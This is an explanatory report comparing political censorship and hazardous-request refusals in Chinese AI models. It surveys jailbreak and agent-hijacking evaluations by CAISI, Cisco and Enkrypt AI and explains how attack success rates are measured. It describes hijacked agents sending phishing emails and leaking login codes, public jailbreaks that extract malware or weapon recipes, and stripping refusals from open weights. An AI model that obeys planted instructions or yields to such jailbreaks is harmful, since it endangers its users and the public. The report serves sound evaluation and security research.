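# Political refusals and hazardous-request refusals in Chinese AI models

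## The two kinds of refusal and how they are tested

Models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI refuse two kinds of request: political questions that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, and hazardous requests, meaning requests for help with serious harm such as weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. In 2025 outside testers reported that the political refusals held up better. A tester who asked about a jailed dissident got a refusal or the official position, while one who asked for help with a cyberattack often got it by using a simple, widely known jailbreak, a technique for getting around refusals. In tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under such a jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested, according to *CAISI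 Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a September 2025 release from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### How a model comes to refuse

A refusal is any reply in which a model declines to answer a question or carry out a request, whether by a stock phrase, a blocked output or an evasion. Refusals can result from training or filtering.

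To build a language model, a developer first fits a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to a huge body of text. At that stage the model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. The developer then trains it further to give good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method, people compare candidate answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the preferred ones more likely. If people prefer a refusal whenever a request is dangerous, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests. This learned tendency to refuse is a model-level safeguard. Because a model picks its words partly by chance, it can refuse a request on one try and answer the same request on the next.

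A company that runs a model for its customers can also place filters around it, known as system-level safeguards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes the company's own filters. After each round of conversation, software checks the user's query against a list of keywords. If a keyword matches, the system sends the query and the answer to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, with written safety standards, and uses V3's assessment to decide whether to retract the exchange. The standards forbid advice on making weapons and on hacking, and require answers to comply with "local policies, laws, and regulations". One filter can therefore serve both kinds of refusal. The same is true of a filter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, whose instructions, printed in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), list politically sensitive topics among the kinds of unsafe content.

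Outsiders cannot easily tell which mechanism produced a refusal, though the form of the reply offers a clue. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They sorted refusals into error messages, canned replies that recur word for word, and refusals that the model writes itself. They take the first two as signs of an outside filter and the third as a product of training. They inferred this from the wording, as they could not inspect the companies' systems.

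### What travels with open weights

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have all released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter. The download includes any refusal behaviour trained into the weights. It does not include the keyword list, the reviewing model or any other filter on the company's servers, because those are separate programs that sit between the user and the model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that political restrictions in the weights come with every copy, while those in the hosting layer apply only to the provider's own service.

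To test R1's safety, DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, on subjects from discrimination to violent crime. It put them to the model with and without the filter, then repeated the test with jailbreaks added to the questions. Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers.

| Share of R1's answers graded unsafe | Plain questions | Questions with a jailbreak |
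|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| Weights with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |

In the bottom row, the attack made the filtered service safer because the service rejected 87.3% of the attacked questions, compared with 27.3% of the plain ones. Under the written standards, the reviewing model must watch for jailbreaks in particular. These are a company's figures about its own product, on its own questions, many of which concern matters far milder than weapons. The gap between the rows is more trustworthy than the level of either, because the model was the same in both and only the filter differed. *DeepSeek-R1* advises developers who use the open model to build a comparable filter, but they are not obliged to.

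A tester therefore has to choose which product to test. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers with no added filter, as a company hosting the model itself might. It tested the closed American models as the public gets them, including their filters. CAISI warns that results might differ on the Chinese developers' own services, especially for safeguards. It also treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusal behaviour altogether.

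### Three tests of hazard safeguards

In the simplest test, the direct request, the tester asks for something harmful in plain words and records whether the model complies. Good requests are hard to write because much security work is legitimate, and a model that explains how a software flaw works may be helping a defender. CAISI's cyber test therefore gives each of its 30 requests a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. A direct-request test measures how a model treats a careless or unskilled user who does not try to hide what they want.

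The tester next makes the same request using a jailbreak, to find out how much effort it takes to undo the refusal. The result depends on how much effort the tester puts in. CAISI tries 30 publicly available jailbreaks on each model and reports the most effective one. It also scores how much relevant detail the answer contains, since a jailbroken model may answer without producing anything useful.

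Agent hijacking is a different problem, in which an attacker plants instructions in the data that an agent reads so that it does the attacker's task instead of the user's. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, for instance by reading and replying to a user's email. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes the standard test. The tester gives the agent a harmless task in a simulated workspace, hides a malicious task in one of the documents, and counts a hijacking if the agent completes the malicious task. The user has done nothing wrong and is usually the victim. Current agents are vulnerable because they take in trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of text.

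A model's results on hijacking can therefore differ from its results on hazardous requests. It could refuse every question about explosives and still forward a user's files to a stranger because an email contained instructions to do so. Hijacking affects models from outside China too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a public competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once, though their success rate varied sharply between models.

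### Two forms of political adherence

In political tests, testers look for adherence to official Chinese positions. A model can adhere by refusing to answer or by giving the official line, which is harder to detect. When Noels and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model about Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, it replied that it could not answer and that it was an assistant made to be "helpful and harmless". *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) reproduces a reply from an Alibaba model that contains no refusal, only praise for the government's encouragement of a healthy internet and for the vibrancy of public discussion in China. A program that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would record that reply as a normal answer, so García-Ferrero and colleagues had another language model grade the replies.

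Researchers classify such replies differently, so their totals are hard to compare. García-Ferrero and colleagues count the reply about the internet as a refusal. Noels and colleagues separate refusals, which they call hard censorship, from answers that leave out facts most other models mention, which they call soft censorship. By their measures, Baidu's model seldom refused to discuss Chinese political figures but often left out such facts, so a count of refusals alone would have made it look open. They say they cannot establish intent. Some omissions may come from the training text, and they cite earlier work in which even Western models avoided topics banned in China when users wrote in simplified Chinese characters.

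CAISI measures how closely a model follows the official line with a "CCP alignment score", the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that the model's answers agree with. Its December 2025 evaluation gave Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a score of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. A bare refusal repeats no talking points, so a model that declined every question would probably score low even though it adhered completely. Language can change the form of adherence as well as its amount. Liu and colleagues gave Chinese-developed models the same political requests in English and in Chinese, and found that in Chinese the models shifted from openly refusing towards deflecting.

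### Attack success rate

Most results on the hazard side come as an attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which an attack obtained the forbidden answer or action:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Suppose a tester sends the same 100 hazardous requests to two models, first unchanged and then with a jailbreak.

| Invented model | Direct requests refused | Jailbroken requests refused | Attack success rate |
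|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 95% |
| Model B | 80 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 30% |

Model A looks safer than Model B on direct requests, but under attack it fails more than three times as often. It refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests when they are made directly, then answers 95 of the same 100 under attack. Training may have tied its refusals so closely to the usual wording of a harmful request that changing the wording is enough to get past them.

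The rate also depends on the denominator. Model A answered five requests without any attack, and if it still answers those five during the attack, the jailbreak overturned 90 of its 95 refusals. Liu and colleagues prefer this measure, the share of initial refusals that an attack overturns, because it excludes requests the model had already answered without an attack.

The number of tries matters even more. If an attack works 30% of the time and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Real attempts are not fully independent, but repeating them still raises the chance of success. When CAISI repeated a set of five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The strength of the attack made an even larger difference. Against one Anthropic model, the best existing hijacking attack succeeded 11% of the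 time, while the best of a set written for that model succeeded 81% of the time. An attack success rate therefore depends on both the model and the attack, and a low rate may only mean that testers used weak attacks or few tries.

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike things. For a comparison to be meaningful, they say, the two rates must estimate comparable quantities, which they don't if one tester reports the best of many tries and another reports a single try. The grader, whether a person or a program, must also measure what it is supposed to measure. If only 40 of Model A's 95 jailbroken answers contained anything usable, a grader who looked for usable help would report a 40% success rate, while one who looked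 only for the absence of a refusal would report 95%. Small test sets also add noise. With 30 requests, a single changed answer moves the rate by more than three percentage points.

### What is in dispute

The dispute is over whether Chinese models really refuse political questions more firmly than hazardous requests and, if they do, whether political control causes the weaker hazard refusals. One reason to doubt the contrast is that the political findings mostly come from plain questions, while the most striking hazard findings come from attacks, which are attempts to get around refusals. A model that gives the official line when asked plainly but gives up hazardous information under attack may be no firmer about politics than about weapons. To find out, a tester would have to put both kinds of request to the same model, both plainly and under attack. Liu and colleagues did attack political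 refusals, and their preliminary results suggest that the models that refuse most often are not the hardest to get around.

A gap between Chinese and American models in refusing hazardous requests is compatible with three explanations. The causal claim is that the political control Chinese rules require of providers takes effort away from safeguards against serious hazards. Those safeguards could also be weak simply because nobody requires them, or could look weak because testers run open weights without a filter. As Liu and colleagues point out, a comparison between countries cannot separate the effects of regulation from those of a model's training data, its architecture and its developer's own choices about alignment.

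## The US government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* describes it as the first comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models by a government agency. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance in fields such as programming, science and mathematics. Its other tests covered agent hijacking, hazardous requests made with a jailbreak, and political questions about China. DeepSeek's models did worse than the American ones on all three. NIST presents each result as a gap between DeepSeek and American models, so the results don't show whether DeepSeek's models hold to political positions more firmly than they refuse hazardous requests.

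### The models and the set-up

CAISI tested DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, along with its May update, R1-0528, and V3.1, released in August. It found V3.1 the most capable of the three and R1-0528 the most secure. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of these, only gpt-oss is open-weight, so it is the fairest comparison with DeepSeek's models. It also performed about as well as R1-0528 on some tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software faults, CAISI reports 43% for gpt-oss, 45% for R1-0528 and 67% for Opus 4. On Cybench, a set of security exercises, gpt-oss scored 50% and R1-0528 36%.

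*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines rather than using the company's service, so the keyword list and reviewing model on DeepSeek's servers played no part. CAISI must have reached GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 through a hosted service, because their weights are not public, although Ticong describes all seven models as run on CAISI's machines. Any filters on that service would have counted in those three models' favour, whereas DeepSeek's models relied on their training alone.

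This set-up is realistic for many users. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese developers' open models made up 17.1% of all downloads on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than American developers' 15.8%. CAISI's results are a less reliable guide to how DeepSeek's own app answers questions.

NIST's release gives two of the three main results as ratios. The absolute figures behind those ratios come from two press accounts of the full report, one by Ticong and the other Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

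| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | American models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents following malicious instructions, average | R1-0528: 12 times more likely | No rate given | NIST |
| Agents trying to send out two-factor login codes | R1: 37% | 4% | Ticong |
| Hijacking attempts that produced phishing emails | V3.1: 48% | None for the leading model | Daily Security Review |
| Overtly malicious requests answered under a jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | 8% | NIST |
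| Misleading party narratives echoed, in English | V3.1: 5% | 2–3% | Ticong |
| Misleading party narratives echoed, in Chinese | V3.1: 12% | 2–3% | Ticong |

### Agent hijacking

In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login credentials.

NIST's ratio of 12 could mean rates of 12% and 1% or rates of 60% and 5%, a difference that would matter to a company deciding whether to use the model. If NIST divided one average by the other, the American average was at most about 8%, because no rate can exceed 100%. The press figures are for R1 and V3.1, the two DeepSeek models that NIST considers less secure, and each figure covers a single kind of attack. According to these figures, between a third and a half of the attempts to hijack DeepSeek's agents worked.

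The American side of the ratio is less clear. NIST compares DeepSeek with American "frontier models" on hijacking but with "reference models" on jailbreaks and party narratives, so the hijacking average may leave out gpt-oss. In earlier work, NIST found that attacks written for a particular model worked far more often than existing attacks. Its release on DeepSeek does not state whether CAISI wrote attacks for each model. If CAISI used the same attacks on every model, the low American rates show resistance to those attacks and perhaps to few others.

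DeepSeek's lower ability is unlikely to explain the gap in hijacking rates. An agent has to be fairly competent to carry out either its user's task or an attacker's, so a weaker agent should fail more often at both. DeepSeek's agents were weaker than GPT-5's at software work, but attackers still hijacked them more often.

### Hazardous requests under a jailbreak

The jailbreak test bears more directly on refusals than the hijacking test, in which the user asks for nothing harmful. CAISI sent the models plainly harmful requests, using what NIST calls a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 refused about 6% of them, while the American reference models refused 92%. Ticong reports that the requests covered phishing, malware and other restricted uses and that the jailbreaks were public, which means an attacker would have needed little skill to do the same.

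Ticong gives a range of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5 to 12% for the American ones. NIST's 94% for R1-0528 falls just outside the first range, and Ticong's account of the growth in downloads also differs slightly from NIST's, so the press figures are best read as approximate. They still suggest that DeepSeek's three models were all close to the maximum. If so, being the "most secure" of them made very little difference on this test, because R1-0528 was at most six points better than the other two.

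It is also unclear how many requests CAISI used in 2025. Its 2026 work describes a set of 30 malicious cyber requests, but one answer to each could not produce a figure of 94%, since 28 of 30 is 93% and 29 of 30 is 97%. In 2025 CAISI must have used a different set, repeated the requests or averaged several scores.

A more serious gap is that NIST gives no rate for the same requests without the jailbreak. R1-0528 might have refused nearly all of them when asked plainly, which would mean that its training had taught it to recognise harmful requests and the jailbreak overcame that training, or it might have answered half of them anyway. DeepSeek's own test of R1's weights, described above, comes closest to providing the missing baseline. Its graders marked 25% of answers unsafe without an attack and 86% with one. That test used an older model and many milder questions, but its results suggest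 that the jailbreak accounted for most of CAISI's 94%. CAISI's 2026 assessments of other Chinese models report both rates.

NIST also gives no separate figure for gpt-oss. If gpt-oss was among the models in Ticong's American range, it answered at most 12% of the attacked requests, even though anyone can download it. Hartford calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, but gives no measurements. Cisco's researchers found in *How Safe Are GPT-OSS-Safeguard Models* that the larger standard version resisted single-message attacks better than other versions of gpt-oss. They also concluded that no open-weight model gives adequate protection over a longer conversation unless its host adds further controls. A good score on single messages could therefore overstate how hard gpt-oss is to misuse.

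NIST's release counts responses but does not measure how much useful help they contained. Ticong describes DeepSeek's outputs as detailed, which suggests more than empty compliance. Still, the 94% figure measures how often the model complied, not the share of attacks it could have made possible.

### Political questions

For the political test, CAISI asked 190 free-response questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review. It checked the answers for Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading. NIST reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models did.

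In Ticong's figures, V3.1 scored 12% in Chinese, four to six times the American level, and 5% in English, roughly double the American level. The absolute numbers are small. If each of the 190 answers had been marked simply pass or fail, V3.1 would have given about 23 answers with a misleading narrative in Chinese and about ten in English, while an American model would have given between four and six. CAISI's score is more finely graded than that, but the English difference could still rest on a handful of answers.

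The levels also look low for a model known for censorship. This may partly reflect CAISI's scoring, since an evasive answer repeats few narratives. The China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) counted complete answers instead. In Chinese, DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers 52% of the time in December 2024, and the first R1 did so 30% of the time. R1-0528 then relied more often on short template replies that evade the question and read like statements from party representatives. Only some of those replies would add to CAISI's count. The China Media Project also found strong political control in DeepSeek's models, using different questions and a different measure, which supports the direction of CAISI's finding.

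CAISI ran the weights without DeepSeek's filters, so the behaviour must come from the weights, as Ticong notes. DeepSeek may have trained the model to take the official line, or the model may have absorbed it from Chinese text. Hartford prefers the second explanation, though he also mentions that Chinese censorship law applies to these models. CAISI's test cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the increase in template replies from R1 to R1-0528 is hard to attribute to the original training text, since both models were built on the same base.

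In its December 2025 evaluation, which also covered Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. NIST had earlier called the same model DeepSeek's most secure. DeepSeek tightened political control in R1-0528 without making the model less secure than its predecessor. This is some evidence against a simple trade-off in which political control takes effort away from security, but three models from one company are too few to refute that idea, and they differed only slightly on jailbreaks.

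### Attacked requests and plain questions

CAISI tested hazardous requests with jailbreaks. It seems to have asked the political questions without them, since neither NIST nor the press accounts mention a jailbreak in connection with those questions. A full comparison would also need results for hazardous requests without jailbreaks and political questions with them.

| | Asked plainly | Asked with a jailbreak |
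|---|---|---|
| Hazardous requests | No rate in NIST's release | R1-0528 answered 94% |
| Political questions | V3.1 echoed 5% of misleading narratives in English and 12% in Chinese | No result reported |

The two filled cells are in different columns and describe different models. A high number means that a safeguard failed in the first row, but that political adherence succeeded in the second. Comparing 94% with 12% therefore doesn't show whether the safeguard or the political adherence is easier to break.

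The jailbreak that got R1-0528 to comply with malware requests might also have made it discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre frankly. If so, its adherence to the official line would be as easy to break as its refusals on malware. If the model had kept to the official line under the same attack, that would be real evidence that DeepSeek had instilled its political behaviour more deeply.

CAISI had sensible reasons to test the two subjects differently. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack has a motive to look for a jailbreak, and the US government sees that person as a security risk. A student curious about Taiwan's history will usually just ask, and the government worries that the answer may mislead the student. Each test reproduces the situation that worried the government, so readers go wrong when they ignore those situations and combine the results into a claim about DeepSeek's priorities.

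### The politics of the report

American officials were testing Chinese models for political content before this evaluation appeared. In July 2025, Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) reported, citing a US government memo, that the State and Commerce Departments were asking Chinese models a standard set of questions in both languages. A State Department official said the government might publish the results to raise awareness of the risks. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, so CAISI's 190 questions may have come from that work.

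The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published the same month, instructed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish evaluations where appropriate. That instruction does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or jailbreaks. NIST describes CAISI's task more broadly, including the capabilities, adoption and security vulnerabilities of foreign systems. CAISI therefore tested for Chinese Communist Party narratives because the White House had told it to.

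The plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. *Trump's Plan for AI*, by CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the framework did not specifically mention misinformation. The plan also called for federal agencies to buy only language models free of "top-down ideological bias", and President Trump signed an order on this the same day. NIST was therefore supposed to drop misinformation as a general concern while it counted misleading narratives in Chinese models.

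In NIST's release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Three models from one Chinese company cannot support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, told Axios he hoped the report would win more bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm, compared the spread of Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids", a reference to the Chinese telecoms company that the US government has treated as a security threat.

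This is a reason to examine what CAISI chose to measure and which models it chose for comparison, but it does not make the measurements wrong.

### Objections and corroboration

Hartford attacked the report as a political hit piece. He is not neutral, since he makes "uncensored" models and believes users should decide what a model will do. He is right that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's weights, but NIST's release doesn't claim that it did. The release says that outsiders can easily manipulate the models, which Hartford accepts. He attributes the jailbreak result to DeepSeek having spent less on safety training, but gives no figures.

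He is more convincing when he separates the ways of using DeepSeek. People who use the company's app send data to servers in China, while people who run the weights on their own hardware do not. NIST's general warning about national security can obscure this difference. The hijacking result, however, also applies to people who run the weights themselves, because an agent on a private server can still read a malicious email.

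Hartford also objects to the choice of comparisons. He is wrong that CAISI included no other open model, since gpt-oss was one of the four American models. But his wider point still holds, because it is hard to separate the effect of nationality from the effect of openness with only one American open-weight model, and CAISI left out the open models of Meta and the French company Mistral. It also did not test earlier American models. If those had failed as often as R1-0528, the gap might reflect how long a company has worked on safeguards more than where it is based. Hartford's complaint that CAISI did not test American models for American bias is a fair criticism of the report's even-handedness, but it does not affect the finding that DeepSeek's models repeat more of the Chinese government's narratives than American models do.

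His remaining objection concerns CAISI's private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot inspect or rerun. Keeping the benchmarks private stops developers from training their models on the questions, but it also means readers must trust CAISI's choice of requests, its graders and its list of misleading narratives. The list requires the most trust, because deciding which statements about Chinese history are misleading takes political as well as factual judgement.

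Another criticism of rankings that count more refusals as better is that refusals can block legitimate security work. In July 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) discussed an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face found that another American company's model had too many guardrails to help with its defence, so it turned to a Chinese open model, which helped more. The case does not undermine CAISI's jailbreak result, because those requests were openly malicious and a defender would have no reason to make them. But it shows why a buyer should not infer from the 94% figure that the American models are safer for every kind of security work.

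CAISI's researchers were more cautious than Lutnick. According to Daily Security Review, they described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, and called for tests in more settings. Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford University reproduced CAISI's data on the spread of Chinese models and cited its finding that many leading models score differently in independent tests than in their developers' own. They used the report for adoption and performance, which does not amount to endorsing its hijacking or jailbreak results.

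Two other tests support the jailbreak result. Researchers at Cisco had already attacked the first R1 with prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and it answered every one. DeepSeek's own test of R1's weights under attack gave a similar figure, 86%, and the company had no incentive to make its model look worse. Since three testers using different questions found rates between 86 and 100%, it is safe to conclude that DeepSeek's 2025 weights offered little resistance to a jailbreak. The two other tests don't support the hijacking ratio, because neither involved an agent with someone else's instructions hidden in its data.

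## Security-firm jailbreak tests of DeepSeek and other Chinese models

Private security firms tested DeepSeek's R1 eight months before CAISI published its evaluation. Cisco and Enkrypt AI (2025), a Boston company that sells AI security software, both released results on 31 January 2025, within weeks of the model's launch. Both reported that attacks succeeded far more often against R1 than against OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Researchers at China Unicom, a state-owned Chinese telecoms company, cited Cisco's figure in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) when they wrote that DeepSeek's models had significant safety deficiencies.

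### Cisco's 50 requests

Cisco's team came from Robust Intelligence, a security firm Cisco had bought, and worked with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a public test set. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced the set to let researchers compare attacks and defences on the same material, and reports trials of 18 attack methods on 33 models.

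For each of 50 harmful requests, Cisco used a program to search automatically for a jailbreak. Cisco defined the attack success rate as the share of requests for which the program found one. The assessment cost less than $50. Fortune (2025) incorrectly described the requests as common jailbreak prompts, although the program supplied the attacks. Cisco does not say how many attempts the program made on each request, or whether it attacked R1's downloaded weights or DeepSeek's own service.

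| Model | Weights | Requests jailbroken, out of 50 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 50 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Open | 48 | 96% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Closed | 43 | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | Closed | 32 | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Closed | 18 | 36% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | Closed | 13 | 26% |

Press accounts disagree about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* gives 26%, the same as o1-preview, while the trade publication Capacity gives 36%. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* also supports 36%, which it gives as the lowest rate apart from o1's. ITPro's own breakdown fits 36% as well. It reports that Claude failed on 87.5% of cybercrime requests and about 26% of the others. Those percentages correspond to seven of eight and 11 of 42, or 18 of 50 in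 total.

*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contains a worse error. It reports that GPT-4o "blocked 86 percent" of harmful prompts and Gemini 64%, but those are the shares that got through. GPT-4o blocked 14% and Gemini 36%, so the paper makes the American models look much safer than Cisco found them.

### How much 50 out of 50 proves

Cisco's attack worked on all 50 requests it tried on R1. Fifty is a small sample, but if the requests are independent, the 95% lower bound on the attack's true success rate is 93 to 94%. An attack that works with probability *p* succeeds 50 times in a row with probability *p*⁵⁰. Setting that chance at 5% gives *p* = 0.05^(1/50), or about 94%. A stricter convention, which allows 2.5% for error on each side, gives about 93%. If the true rate were 90%, the attack would work on all 50 requests in only about one in 200 such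 tests.

Cisco's sample is too small to show that R1 was easier to jailbreak than Llama, the leading American open-weight model of the time. Attacks on Llama succeeded 48 times out of 50, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 86% and 99.5%. If the two models were equally vulnerable and two of the hundred attacks failed, both failures would fall on Llama about a quarter of the time by chance. The difference between R1 and o1-preview is too large to be plausibly explained by sampling error.

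The lower bound also applies only to requests like those in HarmBench and to Cisco's attack. SecurityWeek lists the set's seven categories as cybercrime, misinformation, chemical weapons, copyright violations, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. Reproducing copyrighted text therefore adds as much to the score as helping with a chemical weapon. Fifty requests average about seven per category. If there were seven chemical weapons requests and R1 answered them all, the same calculation would put the lower bound for that category at only about 65%.

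Cisco set every model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters into its choice of words, to 0. At that setting a model picks the most likely word each time, which makes the results easier for other testers to reproduce. A model that is likely to comply with a request will then do so nearly every time, so ITPro was wrong to take the setting to mean that the models were following their safety rules as strictly as possible. Cisco, like CAISI later, gives no figure for the same requests without an attack.

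### Why Enkrypt AI's rates were lower

Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) gives much lower attack success rates for the same model. Using both a basic attack and a more advanced automated one, the company got R1 to produce criminal, sexual, hateful or self-harm content in 45% of tests, most often on criminal planning, guns, illegal weapons and controlled drugs. It also succeeded in 78% of its attempts to obtain malware or other insecure code, and in 13% of attempts in a test it calls CBRN.

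For the other models, Enkrypt AI reports only how many times as vulnerable R1 was. On harmful content, for example, R1 was 11 times as vulnerable as o1 and 2.5 times as vulnerable as GPT-4o. Dividing R1's rates by these multiples gives approximate rates for the American models.

| Enkrypt AI's test | R1 | o1 | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 45% | about 4% | about 8% | about 18% |
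| Malware and insecure code | 78% | about 17% | about 31% | about 62% |
| Chemistry, biology and cybersecurity | 13% | about 4% | about 4% | about 7% |

R1 did worst in every row, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the comparison. The company's headline used the factor of 11, while the gap with GPT-4o on malware was a factor of 1.25.

Enkrypt AI's 45% and Cisco's 100% can both be right, because the companies used different requests, attacks and ways of judging answers. Enkrypt AI does not give its number of requests, so the uncertainty in its figures is unknown. A rate of 13% from 100 requests would be compatible with a true rate between 7% and 21%, but with 1,000 requests the range would be 11% to 15%.

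Enkrypt AI's report defines the third test, called CBRN, as covering chemical, biological and cybersecurity content at graduate level. CBRN normally stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* misleadingly spelled it out that way. The report describes no radiological or nuclear questions, so the 13% is not evidence about nuclear weapons.

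### Whether the answers would have helped anyone

Cisco counted a success when R1 gave an "affirmative answer". It detected refusals automatically and had people check the jailbreaks, but it published none of the answers. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench's own automated judge as trained to approximate human judgement and about as good as GPT-4 at doing so. Cisco does not say whether it used this judge. A judge's ratings can match people's views about which answers look harmful without showing whether the instructions in those answers would work.

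The samples Enkrypt AI published are fairly tame. In its chemistry example, R1 was asked how mustard gas damages DNA and gave a textbook explanation of the biochemistry, with nothing about making or using the gas. In its press material, Enkrypt AI calls this "a clear biosecurity threat", which is hard to accept. Asked for a blog post on terrorist recruitment, R1 described recruiters' methods in broad terms and presented the piece as a way to counter them. The code sample is a short program for DOS, an operating system that fell out of general use decades earlier. The unpublished results may have been worse, since a careful company might withhold the most dangerous ones, but the published evidence doesn't show how many of the 13% would have given real help to someone making a weapon.

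In December 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, wrote that the group had easily obtained accurate instructions from DeepSeek's R1 for making fentanyl, anthrax, cyanide, napalm and the explosive Semtex, among other things. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave detailed recipes for the same items. According to Colville, the jailbreak the group used was about three years old and OpenAI had long since blocked it. OpenAI also closed the group's accounts after a single attempt.

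Colville does not say how often the attempts failed, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. He also does not explain how the group, whose expertise is in media, checked that the instructions were accurate. Still, even a few successes show that the models could be made to answer, and these subjects are much more serious than most of those in HarmBench.

By DeepSeek's own figures, described earlier, its filtered service gave unsafe answers to only 4.3% of jailbroken questions. Colville's group still obtained dangerous material from DeepSeek's website, where the filter was presumably working. DeepSeek's average covered many milder questions and other jailbreaks, so both accounts could be true. Even so, given DeepSeek's figure, Colville should have found it harder to get past the filter with an old public jailbreak.

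*Guided Intelligence*, a later report by Colville, Yang and colleagues funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, found that jailbreaks worked better in English than in Chinese, most noticeably on DeepSeek's models. It also found that Qwen3 resisted jailbreaks better than the older Qwen2.5, though people who keep using the old weights don't benefit. Developers still build on one small Qwen2.5 model, and the second most downloaded version made from it had its refusals removed on purpose. The study is qualitative and again gives no rates. If the difference between languages is real, DeepSeek's hazard safeguards were uneven rather than absent, and English-only tests would make them look weaker than they are for Chinese users.

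### The Anthropic chief executive's claim

Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, said in an interview with *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that his company had run its national security tests on DeepSeek's models (Schneider, 2025). One of the tests checks whether a model will produce information about bioweapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had no blocks at all against producing such information.

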